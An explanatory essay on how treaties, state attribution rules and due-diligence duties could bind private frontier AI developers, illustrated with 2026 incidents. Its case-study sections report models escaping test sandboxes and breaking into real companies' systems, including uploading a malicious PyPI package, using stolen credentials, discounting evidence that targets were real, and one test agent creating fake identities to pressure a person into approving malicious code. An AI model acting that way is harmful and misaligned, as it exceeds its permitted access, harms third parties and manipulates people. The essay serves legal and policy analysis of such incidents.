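# Binding private AI developers through treaties between states

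## Why treaties bind states, and what that means for AI companies

Treaties are written agreements in which states take on legal duties towards one another. Governments have used them to limit weapons, share out the seabed and phase out harmful chemicals, and in recent years scholars and politicians have proposed several for artificial intelligence. Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta build most of the systems these proposals concern, but companies do not sign treaties. Whether a treaty can still govern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, depends on how international law assigns duties and on what each state then does at home.

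### What a treaty is

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) is the treaty that sets out the main rules on treaties. Article 2 defines a treaty as an international agreement "concluded between States in written form and governed by international law", whatever its title, so a protocol or a pact can be a treaty. Under Article 6, every state has the capacity to conclude treaties, and no article gives companies that capacity. Agreements between states and "other subjects of international law" fall outside the Convention, but under Article 3 they keep whatever legal force they otherwise have.

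Under Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty in force binds its parties, who must perform it in good faith. This is the old rule of *pacta sunt servanda*, "agreements must be kept". Under Article 27, a party cannot use its internal law to justify a failure to perform. For example, a government that had promised to license AI training runs could not justify breaking that promise on the grounds that its parliament had voted down the licensing bill.

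Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state (a state that is not a party) without that state's consent. If every state except the United States ratified an AI treaty, the United States would have no obligations under it. A company has less protection than a third state, because once its home state (where it is incorporated or has its headquarters) joins a treaty, that state can pass laws binding the company without the company's consent.

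The Convention has 119 parties, according to the United Nations. The United States signed but never ratified it, though American officials accept much of the text as customary law, which is unwritten law that comes from states' consistent practice.

### Who can hold duties under international law

An international legal person is an entity that can hold rights and duties directly under international law. States qualify automatically. For other entities, the leading authority is the International Court of Justice's *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949). The case arose after assassins in Jerusalem killed Count Folke Bernadotte, the UN mediator in Palestine, in September 1948. The General Assembly asked whether the UN, which is not a state, could bring a claim against the state responsible. The court held unanimously that it could claim for damage to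 the UN itself, and by 11 votes to 4 that it could claim for damage to the victim.

The International Court of Justice started from the premise that the subjects of a legal system need not all be alike or hold the same rights. It then noted that the UN's founders had given it organs, special tasks, a claim on members' assistance, and the power to conclude agreements with those members. Without legal personality, the UN could not do this work, since any claim would need the joint action of 58 or more foreign ministries. The court concluded that the UN was an international person but not a state, because a state has all the rights and duties that international law recognises, while an organisation's depend on its purposes and functions.

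The opinion treats the category of legal persons as open, and nothing in its reasoning stops states from giving companies rights or duties by treaty. Many investment treaties already give foreign companies the right to take a government to arbitration. But the UN got its legal personality from states that had created it for public tasks, whereas a company is created under domestic company law and has only the international rights and duties that a treaty specifically gives it. No treaty so far places safety duties directly on a frontier developer.

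### How a treaty duty reaches a company

States therefore usually accept a duty under a treaty, and each state then turns it into laws, licences and penalties for people and companies, a process known as domestic implementation. For instance, after the Montreal Protocol of 1987 capped the production of ozone-depleting chemicals, Congress wrote limits into the Clean Air Act, and the Environmental Protection Agency gave each manufacturer an allowance. A manufacturer that exceeded its allowance broke American law but not the Protocol, because it was not a party to the Protocol.

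Some treaties do not need the second step. Domestic courts and officials can apply a self-executing treaty without further legislation. American courts, for example, applied the 1929 Warsaw Convention on air travel directly to airlines when injured passengers sued. Whether a treaty is self-executing depends largely on its wording and on the country's constitution. In the United Kingdom, a treaty does not change domestic law until Parliament legislates. In the United States, some treaties are self-executing, but in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court refused to enforce a treaty duty to comply with an international judgment because Congress had not legislated. A frontier AI treaty built on licences and criminal penalties would almost certainly need a statute in both countries.

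The kind of duty the state accepts also matters. An obligation of result requires the state to achieve a stated outcome. The Montreal Protocol's production ceilings work this way, so a country that exceeds its ceiling is in breach however hard its officials tried. An obligation of conduct requires the state to make a specified effort. Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, each party must pursue measures aimed at its emissions target, but missing the target is not in itself a breach.

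In an AI treaty, states might promise that no developer on their territory will let a model under test reach the open internet, or they might promise to take all reasonable measures to prevent it. Under the first wording, a single escape proves the breach. This makes a breach easier for other parties to establish, but it leaves a government answerable for a contractor's error that it had no means of seeing. Governments would probably be more willing to sign the second, though other parties would find it harder to enforce because they would have to show what a reasonable government would have done.

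Most international texts on AI, such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, are soft law. They state commitments or principles but have no legal force, so they create neither kind of duty. Villalobos and Maas's *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* traces these texts from hundreds of sets of ethics principles to the declarations of the AI safety summits at Bletchley and Seoul. It dates the first binding instruments to 2024, with the European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI. The AI Act applies to companies directly because EU member states have, by treaty, given the Union power to make law. No worldwide body has a comparable power over AI.

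### A few companies in a few states

In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026) writes that when UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact in 2024, they committed themselves to bring their digital legislation into line with international law but merely "call[ed]" on technology companies to respect human rights. Chesterman does not dismiss soft law, and notes that human rights norms also began with commitments that had wide participation but shallow obligations. He worries about who holds power, because a small number of firms in a small number of jurisdictions decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it.

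States still have strong powers over markets, strategic inputs and the firms themselves. American export controls on advanced chips restrict who can obtain the computing power for frontier training. In January 2025 the Biden administration also adopted controls on the weights (the numerical parameters produced by training) of certain closed models. The next administration declined to enforce that rule and moved to rescind it, but kept controls on chips. By mid-2026 it had provided for government review of frontier models before release, but on a voluntary basis and with classified benchmarks.

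Chesterman concludes that states' authority no longer matches the sources of power that matter most. His examples suggest a slightly narrower conclusion. The American government could control both chips and weights, but chose to keep one set of controls and drop the other, so the main home state seems to lack will more than legal power. Even a willing home state would depend on the companies for technical knowledge. Most other states host no frontier developer, and their leverage is roughly limited to access to their markets.

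### The break-ins of 2026

A series of accidents in 2026 makes these ideas concrete. Developers test models for hacking skill before release, often with a "capture the flag" exercise in which the model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine to retrieve hidden data. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to get out of an isolated test environment and had then entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

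That disclosure prompted a review of 141,006 test runs, and Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. In its September alignment assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, and reported that a search of roughly 481 million transcripts had found no others as severe. All four happened in tests built by one outside contractor, Irregular. Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models ran without the safeguards against hacking in Anthropic's released products.

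In the incident that most worried Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model used credentials from one of them to get into a security vendor's database. Over four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target and reached several hundred rows of production data. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when its written reasoning identified the system as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task. When Anthropic first contacted the affected organisations, the two it could reach had not noticed anything.

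In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, but by September it had found two faults in the models themselves. The models reasoned in a biased way, discounting evidence that the targets were real, and they pursued the task recklessly. When Anthropic's researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, the model still took offensive actions unless the evidence was unambiguous. Rules on sealed test environments would deal with an operational failure, but regulators would also need to scrutinize training if the models were at fault.

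Other developers had used the same contractor. In early August, Meta disclosed that a misconfiguration by Irregular had let one of Meta's models onto the internet, where it exploited a vulnerability in a third party's service (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*). Google's case became public on 18 September. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, once by guessing passwords and twice with credentials it found in a public repository. Google said that the model had stopped after identifying the companies as real. It also said that the intrusions had caused no damage and that it did not regard them as misalignment (Xinhua, 2026, *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test*).

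According to Ortutay, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, told reporters that Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during its own tests. In one instance, an agent created fake online identities to pressure a person into approving malicious code. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters.

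By contrast, no published account suggests that a government ordered or knew of the intrusions in the company-run tests. Outsiders learned of them when the companies chose to disclose them or journalists found out. Irregular, the contractor, says it notified the relevant developers in late July, yet Sabin credits *The Wall Street Journal* with first reporting Google's incidents in September. Irregular's home country is also uncertain, since Ortutay places the company in San Francisco, while Freestone (2026), in *AI Security Test Targeted Real Companies After a Naming Error*, calls it Israeli.

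### The Call for Control and the American refusal

On 21 September 2026, three days after Google's confirmation, the office of the President of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Leaders or foreign ministers of 20 states, including Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, had signed it, as had the President of the European Commission. They referred to AI systems that had recently gained unauthorised access to real-world computers, and they made separate requests of each group they addressed.

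The signatories asked companies to be open about their safety procedures, to accept "mandatory pre-deployment testing", and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and widen access to expertise. They also wanted UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The whole statement is soft law, and although it asks companies to accept "mandatory" testing, only a state can make testing mandatory.

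Neither the United States nor China was among the original signatories. The next day, at the UN General Assembly, President Trump said that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, as quoted in Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He said the United States would encourage the technology while watching it closely. At the same debate, Secretary-General António Guterres called for work towards a multilateral risk management framework with independent oversight.

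Trump's refusal matters more than the number of signatures, because the United States is the home state of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Other states can still reach those companies in some ways through their own territory and markets.

### The legal routes

- States promise to legislate, license and inspect, and then enforce those rules against companies.
- A company's conduct counts as the state's own under the rules of attribution.
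- A state answers for its own failure to take reasonable care over a company.
- A state authorises private activity beforehand and supervises it afterwards, as in space law.
- A sponsoring state vouches for a company that also contracts with an international body, as in seabed mining.
- A treaty channels liability for an accident to the operator.
- A state applies its own law to companies or subsidiaries abroad.
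- A treaty places obligations on companies themselves.
- Governments and companies sign a joint pledge, which has no binding force.
- Companies take part in negotiations and international bodies, where their heads have already appeared before the Security Council.

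## When a company's conduct counts as the state's own

Suppose an AI treaty forbids states to release models capable of breaking into computer networks, and a company in one member country releases such a model. Whether its home state has broken the treaty depends first on attribution, the rules for when conduct legally counts as the state's own. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out these rules in its *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act only when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations.

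The Articles are not a treaty, but courts rely on them heavily. The United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012), which reprints them with the Commission's commentary, records 154 references by courts and tribunals up to January 2010. In 2007 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) accepted Articles 4 and 8 as customary law but did not decide whether Articles 5 and 11 have the same status.

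International law does not normally attribute private conduct to a state. The Commission notes that the law could in theory attribute to a state everything done by companies incorporated there. It avoids this partly to confine responsibility to the state as an organisation and partly to respect the autonomy of people who act on their own account. So the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026 are not acts of the United States merely because the companies are American. A claimant would have to show that one of the exceptions applies.

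### The four main rules

Under Article 4, the "conduct of any State organ shall be considered an act of that State", whether the organ is a parliament, a court, a ministry or a town council. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so the tests it runs on models count as the UK's conduct. Under Article 7, they still count if its staff exceed their authority or ignore instructions. A government also cannot avoid the rule by giving an agency separate legal personality.

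Article 5 covers bodies outside the government that are "empowered by the law of that State" to exercise "elements of the governmental authority", as long as they are acting in that capacity. The Commission gives the example of a railway company with police powers, whose arrests would count as state conduct but whose ticket sales would not. Similarly, if a statute let a private testing firm forbid the release of dangerous AI models, the firm's bans would be acts of the state, but its consultancy work would not.

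The Commission adds that the law must specifically confer public authority on the company. Permitting an activity as part of general regulation is not enough. A government can therefore license an AI training run without becoming answerable for it as the state's own act.

Article 8 covers private people and companies that act on a state's "instructions" or under its "direction or control". Any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the conduct that caused the complaint. If an intelligence agency told a developer to use its model to enter a foreign ministry's network, the intrusion would be the state's act. The case is harder if the agency orders a lawful test on its own servers, but the model also enters a foreign hospital's servers. According to the Commission, a state that gives lawful instructions does not generally assume the risk that they will be carried out unlawfully, so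 a tribunal would consider whether the intrusion was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. If the agency had effective control of the operation, though, the intrusion would be attributable to the state even if the developer had ignored a particular order.

Under Article 11, private conduct becomes the state's own after the fact to the extent that the state "acknowledges and adopts" it. The leading example is the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in 1979. The ICJ did not treat the militants' initial attack as Iran's act, but it held that the occupation became Iran's act once Ayatollah Khomeini and other authorities had approved it and decided to continue it. A government might similarly adopt a company's conduct if the company's model stole data abroad and the government announced that it would keep the data until the victim's government made concessions.

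A state would not adopt a company's conduct merely by praising it, and possibly not even by quietly using the data. Unknown men abducted Dragan Nikolić, a war-crimes suspect, and delivered him to the NATO-led force in Bosnia. A trial chamber found that the force had benefited from the abduction but had not adopted it.

### How much control is enough

Most disputes about private developers would depend on the meaning of "control" in Article 8. Two international courts have interpreted it differently in cases about armed groups.

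In *Nicaragua* (1986), the ICJ had to decide whether the United States was responsible for atrocities by the contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government. The United States had financed, organised, trained and equipped them, and had helped them choose targets. The court held the United States responsible for its own support, but refused to attribute the contras' conduct in general to it, because even a force that depended heavily on American help could have committed the violations without American control. For that, Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the violations took place.

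The Appeals Chamber of the UN's criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a less demanding test in *Tadić* (1999). Duško Tadić was a Bosnian Serb on trial for crimes in the Bosnian war, and which laws of war applied depended partly on whether the conflict was international. The judges found that it was, because Yugoslavia had "overall control" of the Bosnian Serb forces. Supplying money and equipment was not enough for overall control. The state also had to help plan and supervise military operations, but it did not need to direct each act. The judges reasoned that an organised group normally carries out a series of activities, and that a state should not be able to act through such a group and then disown it when it breaks the law.

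In *Bosnian Genocide* (2007), Bosnia asked the ICJ to hold Serbia responsible for the massacre by Bosnian Serb forces at Srebrenica. Bosnia relied on the overall control test from *Tadić*. It also argued that genocide consists of many acts spread over time and place, so the court should assess control over the whole campaign. The court rejected both arguments. It observed that the criminal tribunal's job was to try individuals, and that the test for whether a war is international need not be the test for whether a state is responsible for a particular killing. It said the overall control test would stretch the link between the conduct of a state's organs and the state's responsibility "almost to breaking point". The court also held that the attribution rules do not change with the gravity of the wrong, unless states have clearly agreed on a special rule.

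The choice of test could decide an AI case. If a government funded a lab's hacking research, helped plan it and reviewed progress every month, and a test run then damaged a hospital network abroad, the government would probably be responsible under the *Tadić* approach. Under the ICJ's approach, the hospital's state would have to show that officials controlled that particular run, and only the lab and the government would have the records needed to show it.

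The reasoning in *Tadić* seems to fit companies fairly well, since they have managers and a chain of command. But a government drafting an AI treaty should assume the stricter test, because the ICJ has confirmed it for disputes between states. According to a survey in Lexology, the tribunal in *Bayindir v Pakistan* suggested that investment cases might call for a different level of control, and the tribunal in *Oschadbank v Russia* reflected this view but decided the case on orthodox grounds.

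### Why state ownership does not settle the matter

The Commission starts from the general rule that a company is legally separate from its shareholders, except where the separation is a device for fraud or evasion. A company's later conduct therefore does not become the state's merely because the state founded the company, or owns it and can appoint its directors. If owning shares were enough, a Gulf government could be answerable for tests in San Francisco because its sovereign fund held a stake in an American developer.

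In *SEDCO*, a case that followed Iran's revolution, a state-owned oil company had taken over property. The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal did not attribute the seizure to Iran because there was no proof that Iran had used its ownership of the company to direct it. The tribunal did attribute a company's conduct to Iran in cases where the company was exercising public powers, or where the state had used its ownership to bring about a particular result. The Berne Union's *State responsibility for acts of SOEs*, a short guide to state-owned enterprises, therefore describes Article 8 as a high threshold that depends on a specific factual relationship.

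Some investment tribunals have been more generous to claimants. In *Helnan v Egypt*, the tribunal attributed to Egypt the actions of a wholly state-owned company in the privatisation of tourism, whether or not a law had formally given the company governmental authority. The tribunal relied on the company's active role in carrying out a government programme on the government's behalf, as well as on its state ownership.

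### A Chinese developer with a Party committee

Some Chinese developers have state funds as shareholders and an internal Communist Party committee. The shares alone prove little, for the reasons above, but the committee may give a claimant a stronger argument. Article 4 covers any body that is a state organ under domestic law, but domestic labels are not conclusive. The Commission points out that police count as state organs even where domestic law treats them as independent. A claimant could similarly argue that a party which leads the state is in substance part of it.

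Even if a tribunal agreed, only the committee's own decisions would count as acts of China. To hold China responsible for the company's decision to train or release a model, the claimant would still have to prove that the committee had ordered or controlled it. A written order to release a model in violation of a treaty would probably be enough, but regular meetings and general political influence would not. An order or control would be hard to prove because a foreign government would rarely see the committee's minutes.

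### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A defence contract also has a limited effect on whether a developer's conduct counts as the state's. When soldiers use a commercial model to select targets, their conduct is the state's under Article 4, whoever built the model. If the military directs the developer's engineers in a particular operation, Article 8 may cover their work too. The rest of the developer's business, including the training of its next model, remains private conduct.

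The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic gives some idea of how far a government can direct a lab that supplies it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the facts from the court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work, but its contracts still ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused two days later. In March Hegseth found that Claude presented a significant supply chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

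The latest ruling came on 25 September, when a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support", as quoted by Bot Mutiny, for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a national-security risk of the kind the procurement law covers. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the company argued the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with a California court's decision on a parallel designation. On 20 November, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

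Anthropic's refusal is good evidence that the American government did not direct the company. A customer that could give orders would not have needed an ultimatum, or had to remove the product when the company refused. The evidence is limited because the dispute was over what the military could do with Claude, and the military's use was American conduct either way. If Anthropic had given in, the government would have gained more freedom to use the model but no obvious control over how the company trained it. The ruling may still make other companies more compliant. Compliance out of fear of losing contracts is some way short of effective control, but if officials attached specific orders to the threat, Article 8 could apply to whatever the company did in response.

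### The NSA's request for a pause

News reports in December 2026 described a more direct intervention by the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service. The agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and to confine further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). The labs had been making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption.

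On 6 December, VandeHei (2026) wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that it was unclear whether all the labs had paused. A day later, in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, Constantin (2026) cited a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused.

The request is clearly an act of the United States, since the NSA is a state organ and the Commission treats even informal guidance to industry as attributable. The companies' earlier research is not, because nobody in government had ordered it. The pause falls between the two. Whether it is attributable would matter if, for example, a treaty obliged states to share serious software weaknesses with one another and a lab kept one secret because the NSA had told it to. The lab's silence would then arguably be conduct on the state's instructions. The case would be weaker if the NSA had only made a polite request and the lab had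 stayed silent for its own reasons.

The small team is the most likely to fall under Article 8. If the NSA chose the team's problems and decided what happened to the results, it would control that work in the sense the ICJ requires. The NSA is also considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and limits on what commercial users can do, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Such rules would be regulation, and regulating work does not make it the state's own.

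VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. A government that can veto a release has power over the company, but Article 8 concerns control that the state actually exercised over the conduct. If officials allow the release of a dangerous model, the better claim is usually that they failed in their duty to prevent harm by private actors.

### A nationalised project

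Attribution is straightforward if a government nationalises a lab by turning it into a department. Every training run, leak and botched test then falls under Article 4, including those that broke internal rules. But if the government instead buys all the shares and leaves the company in place, a claimant would still have to prove that the company was exercising public powers or acting under the state's specific direction. The ICJ does treat a body as a state organ, whatever its formal status, if it is completely dependent on the state, and a tribunal can disregard a company that exists only as a device for evasion. Both tests are hard to meet. The general rules therefore give governments a reason to keep some distance from their labs, which is awkward if the aim is closer oversight.

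### Writing a different rule into the treaty

States can replace these tests by treaty. Under Article 55, the general rules give way where special rules of international law govern the same point (*lex specialis*). The Commission specifically mentions that a treaty might define "the State" in a way that changes the usual attribution results. An AI treaty could provide that any training run above a stated amount of computing power counts as an act of the state where it takes place. A claimant would then have to prove the run and the breach, but not the company's relationship with its government. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty already makes states responsible for private activities in space.

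The drafting would need to be explicit, because the ICJ required in *Bosnian Genocide* that a special rule be "clearly expressed". The general rules also continue to apply on any point that the treaty does not cover. In *Archer Daniels Midland v Mexico*, for example, the tribunal found that the investment chapter of the North American trade agreement displaced the general rules on breach but not those on countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps that an injured state may take in response.

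The obvious objection is that states would refuse to accept responsibility for engineers they do not employ and errors they may not know about. The burden would fall mainly on the United States and China. The Commission's own examples of special definitions support this objection because they mostly narrow a state's exposure, such as "federal clauses" that limit a central government's obligations for its provinces. Disputes could also escalate. If a contractor's misconfigured test counted as an act of the United States, the victim's government could demand reparation from Washington and take countermeasures if Washington refused.

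The objection that states don't control private developers is serious but weaker than it sounds, because states already answer for independent courts and provincial governments that they cannot command. A state held responsible for a developer's conduct could also recover its losses from the company under domestic law. The rule would be reciprocal, so the United States could hold China responsible for a Chinese developer's conduct without having to prove that the Communist Party directed it. A clause covering everything a frontier developer does would very probably fail. One limited to a few dangerous activities that already need a government licence seems more realistic, because the state would at least know what it was answering for.

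### AI agents that states deploy themselves

The general rules also have a gap when a government uses an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision. Article 8 refers to a "person or group of persons", and software is neither. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, addresses this gap as part of a larger proposal for states to build agents that follow instructions except where doing so would breach a designated treaty. Other parties could then trust the agents' design and would need less intrusive monitoring.

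The article rejects legal personhood for agents as unnecessary and possibly counterproductive. It argues for an evolving reading of the Commission's Articles that would attribute an agent's acts to the state that deploys it, and suggests that states could confirm this in the treaty the agent follows. This seems a small step for an agent run by a ministry, since the officials who launch it are already state organs. Attribution is less clear when an agent exceeds its instructions, because Article 7 was written for organs, persons and entities. An express clause would remove the doubt. The proposal leaves aside agents deployed by private actors, so it would bind a defence ministry's agents but not those a frontier developer runs for itself or sells to customers.

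## The duty of states to take reasonable care over companies

A state may be responsible for failing to restrain a company even when the company's conduct does not count as the state's own. The standard is due diligence, the duty to take reasonable care to stop private actors from causing a given harm. The wrongful act is the government's omission, such as failing to pass a law or inspect a site, so a claimant does not have to prove that officials controlled the company. Due diligence is an obligation of conduct, so the harm alone does not prove a breach.

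No general treaty defines the duty. Judges and arbitrators developed it in disputes about factory fumes, naval mines, genocide and wastewater, and in 2025 the International Court of Justice applied it to greenhouse gases.

### Trail Smelter: damage by a private factory

In the 1920s and 1930s a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, released sulphur dioxide that drifted across the border and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. The United States took up the farmers' case, and the two governments sent it to a tribunal under a 1935 convention. In 1938 the tribunal awarded $78,000 for harm done between 1932 and 1937, according to InforMEA, the UN's portal on environmental agreements.

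The final award, reprinted in the United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941), dealt with future harm. The arbitrators held that no state may use its territory, or permit others to use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, and that the injury must be established by "clear and convincing" evidence. They held Canada responsible for the smelter's conduct and prescribed controls on how the plant operated.

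The award established that one state can be held responsible by another for damage caused by a private company. The arbitrators had little reason to ask how careful Canada had been, because Canada had agreed in advance to let them decide the compensation.

### Corfu Channel: what the state knew

On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters. According to the British claim, 44 officers and men died and 42 were injured. In *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), the ICJ could not establish who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because the Albanian authorities must have known about the minefield and had warned nobody. The court relied on "every State's obligation not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights.

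Britain had to prove that Albania knew about the mines. The court refused to infer knowledge merely from Albania's control of its waters, or to shift the burden of proof. But a foreign government usually cannot gather evidence inside another state's territory, so the court let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence as long as it left no reasonable doubt. Albania had watched the strait closely enough to fire towards British cruisers that May. The court's naval experts sent a blacked-out motor ship past a lookout post on a moonless night, and observers on shore saw and heard it clearly. The judges concluded that the lookouts must have noticed the minelayers, who would have needed at least two hours. Even if the mines had been laid only the night before, Albania had almost two hours to warn the destroyers after its lookouts reported them approaching.

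A foreign government cannot see inside an American data centre, so in an AI case it would have to draw inferences from safety reports, officials' statements or records of meetings.

### The 2001 articles: permits, assessments and warnings

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) turned the general duty into a set of steps. Under Article 3, a state must take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm across its borders, or at least to minimise the risk. It must require prior authorisation for hazardous activities and base each decision on an assessment of the possible harm. It must also notify and consult the states likely to be affected, and warn them without delay in an emergency.

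The risks covered by Article 2 include a low probability of disastrous harm as well as a high probability of significant harm. This suits AI, where many of the feared accidents are unlikely but very large. Article 14 is less helpful because it lets a state withhold information vital to its national security or to industrial secrets. This exception could cover most of what a neighbouring government would want to know about a frontier developer.

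The International Law Commission's articles on preventing transboundary harm are not a treaty. Pemmaraju (2023), who was the Commission's rapporteur on the subject, writes in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the General Assembly took note of them. The Commission's page *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* (2015) lists no UN treaty based on them. They therefore bind states only where they reflect customary law.

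### Bosnian Genocide: influence and a serious risk

In *Bosnian Genocide*, the International Court of Justice (2007) held that Serbia had broken its separate duty to prevent genocide, even though the court did not attribute the Srebrenica massacre of over 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men to Serbia. The authorities in Belgrade had close political, military and financial ties to the perpetrators, and could hardly have been unaware of the serious risk once Bosnian Serb forces had decided to occupy Srebrenica. Serbia did not show that its authorities had done anything to stop the killing.

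The court held that the duty requires a state to use "all means reasonably available" to it, and that how much a state must do depends on its capacity to influence the people concerned. The duty to act begins when the state learns of a serious risk, or should normally have learned of it. A state cannot defend itself by proving that its efforts would have failed, partly because several states acting together might have succeeded. But a state breaches the duty only if the genocide takes place.

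The judges said they were interpreting the Genocide Convention and not setting a general rule for every duty of prevention, but the ICJ used their account of due diligence in its climate opinion 18 years later.

### Pulp Mills: enforcing the rules

Uruguay authorised two pulp mills on a river it shares with Argentina, and Argentina sued under a 1975 treaty on the river. The International Court of Justice (2010) held that due diligence requires a state to adopt appropriate rules, exercise "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement", and monitor both public and private operators.

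The court also held that general international law requires an environmental impact assessment before a project that may cause significant harm across a border. Monitoring must then continue throughout the project's life. Each state decides what the assessment contains, based on the project's size and likely effects. An equivalent rule for AI would require a government to have a dangerous training run assessed but would let it choose the tests.

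Argentina won only part of its case. According to the court's overview, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)*, Uruguay broke the treaty by not informing the joint river commission before issuing the first environmental permits. But the court found no conclusive evidence that Uruguay had been careless or that the mill then operating had harmed the river.

### The climate opinion of 2025

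In July 2025 the ICJ advised the General Assembly on states' duties regarding climate change. The United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) identifies the wrongful act as a state's own failure to regulate, such as not passing laws to limit the emissions of companies under its jurisdiction. A claimant therefore does not need to show that the companies' emissions are attributable to the state, as some governments had argued they are not. The opinion is not binding, but it is the clearest statement so far that weak regulation of private companies can itself break international law.

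The court called the standard of care for the climate "stringent", mainly because the risk threatens every state and the reports of the UN's climate science panel put it beyond dispute. More generally, the required care rises with the probability and seriousness of the harm. States must look for the scientific information they need and cannot wait for certainty before acting. Drawing on a 2011 opinion about seabed mining, the court added that a state fails in its duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks".

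The stringent standard would probably not apply to AI on the same grounds, because scientists disagree much more about its largest risks. The General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, and its reports could eventually give judges something similar to rely on. The evidence is already good for narrower dangers, such as models that break into computer networks.

### Applying the duty to the 2026 break-ins

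Suppose one of the 15 systems that ran Claude Mythos 5's malicious package belonged to a Portuguese hospital, and Portugal brought a claim against the United States as the developer's home state. The claim would depend on the harm in Portugal, since a break-in that affected only American systems would give no foreign government a claim. A tribunal would then have to decide whether the United States knew or should have known of the risk, whether it could act, and whether it took reasonable measures given the danger.

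American officials apparently did not know of the company-run break-ins before OpenAI's disclosure in July. Under *Corfu Channel*, the companies' presence on American soil would not prove that officials knew. Portugal could argue that they should have known of the danger because developers were testing the models for hacking skill. But the failure, an internet connection that a contractor had left open, was fairly specific, and a tribunal might well decide that officials could not have been expected to foresee it.

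The answer would be different for a similar accident in October, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all confirmed incidents by then. Officials would also be in a weak position if a developer had told them privately about stolen passwords that still worked and they had not passed on the warning, since their silence would closely resemble Albania's about the mines.

The United States has the capacity to control companies on its territory through its courts, inspectors and legal powers, and the administration has reportedly blocked several unreleased models. A lack of legislation would not excuse the United States, since domestic law is no defence to a breach of international law. If Irregular, the testing contractor, is an Israeli company, Israel might also owe a duty of care, but it would have less capacity to act if the tests ran on American servers for American clients.

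**Reasonable measures.** For an accident in October, the result would depend largely on the rules in force:

- With no rules on hacking tests, Portugal would have a strong argument, since the government knew of the danger and had left the matter to the companies.
- A voluntary review of models before release would help the government only if it covered the safety of the tests themselves. Even then, officials would have no power over a company that declined to take part.
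- If the law required sealed test environments but nobody inspected them, *Pulp Mills* would favour Portugal, because a state must also enforce its rules.
- If inspectors had checked the contractor and it had hidden the open connection from them, the United States would probably have met its duty, however much the hospital had lost.

The care a state should take depends partly on how dangerous the model is. A government can reasonably leave tests of a weak model to the developer. It should demand more for a model that can break into real companies, especially after Anthropic found in September that Mythos 5 could keep attacking despite signs that its targets were real. A rule that only required developers to tell the model about its surroundings would now look inadequate.

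### Is the standard too vague?

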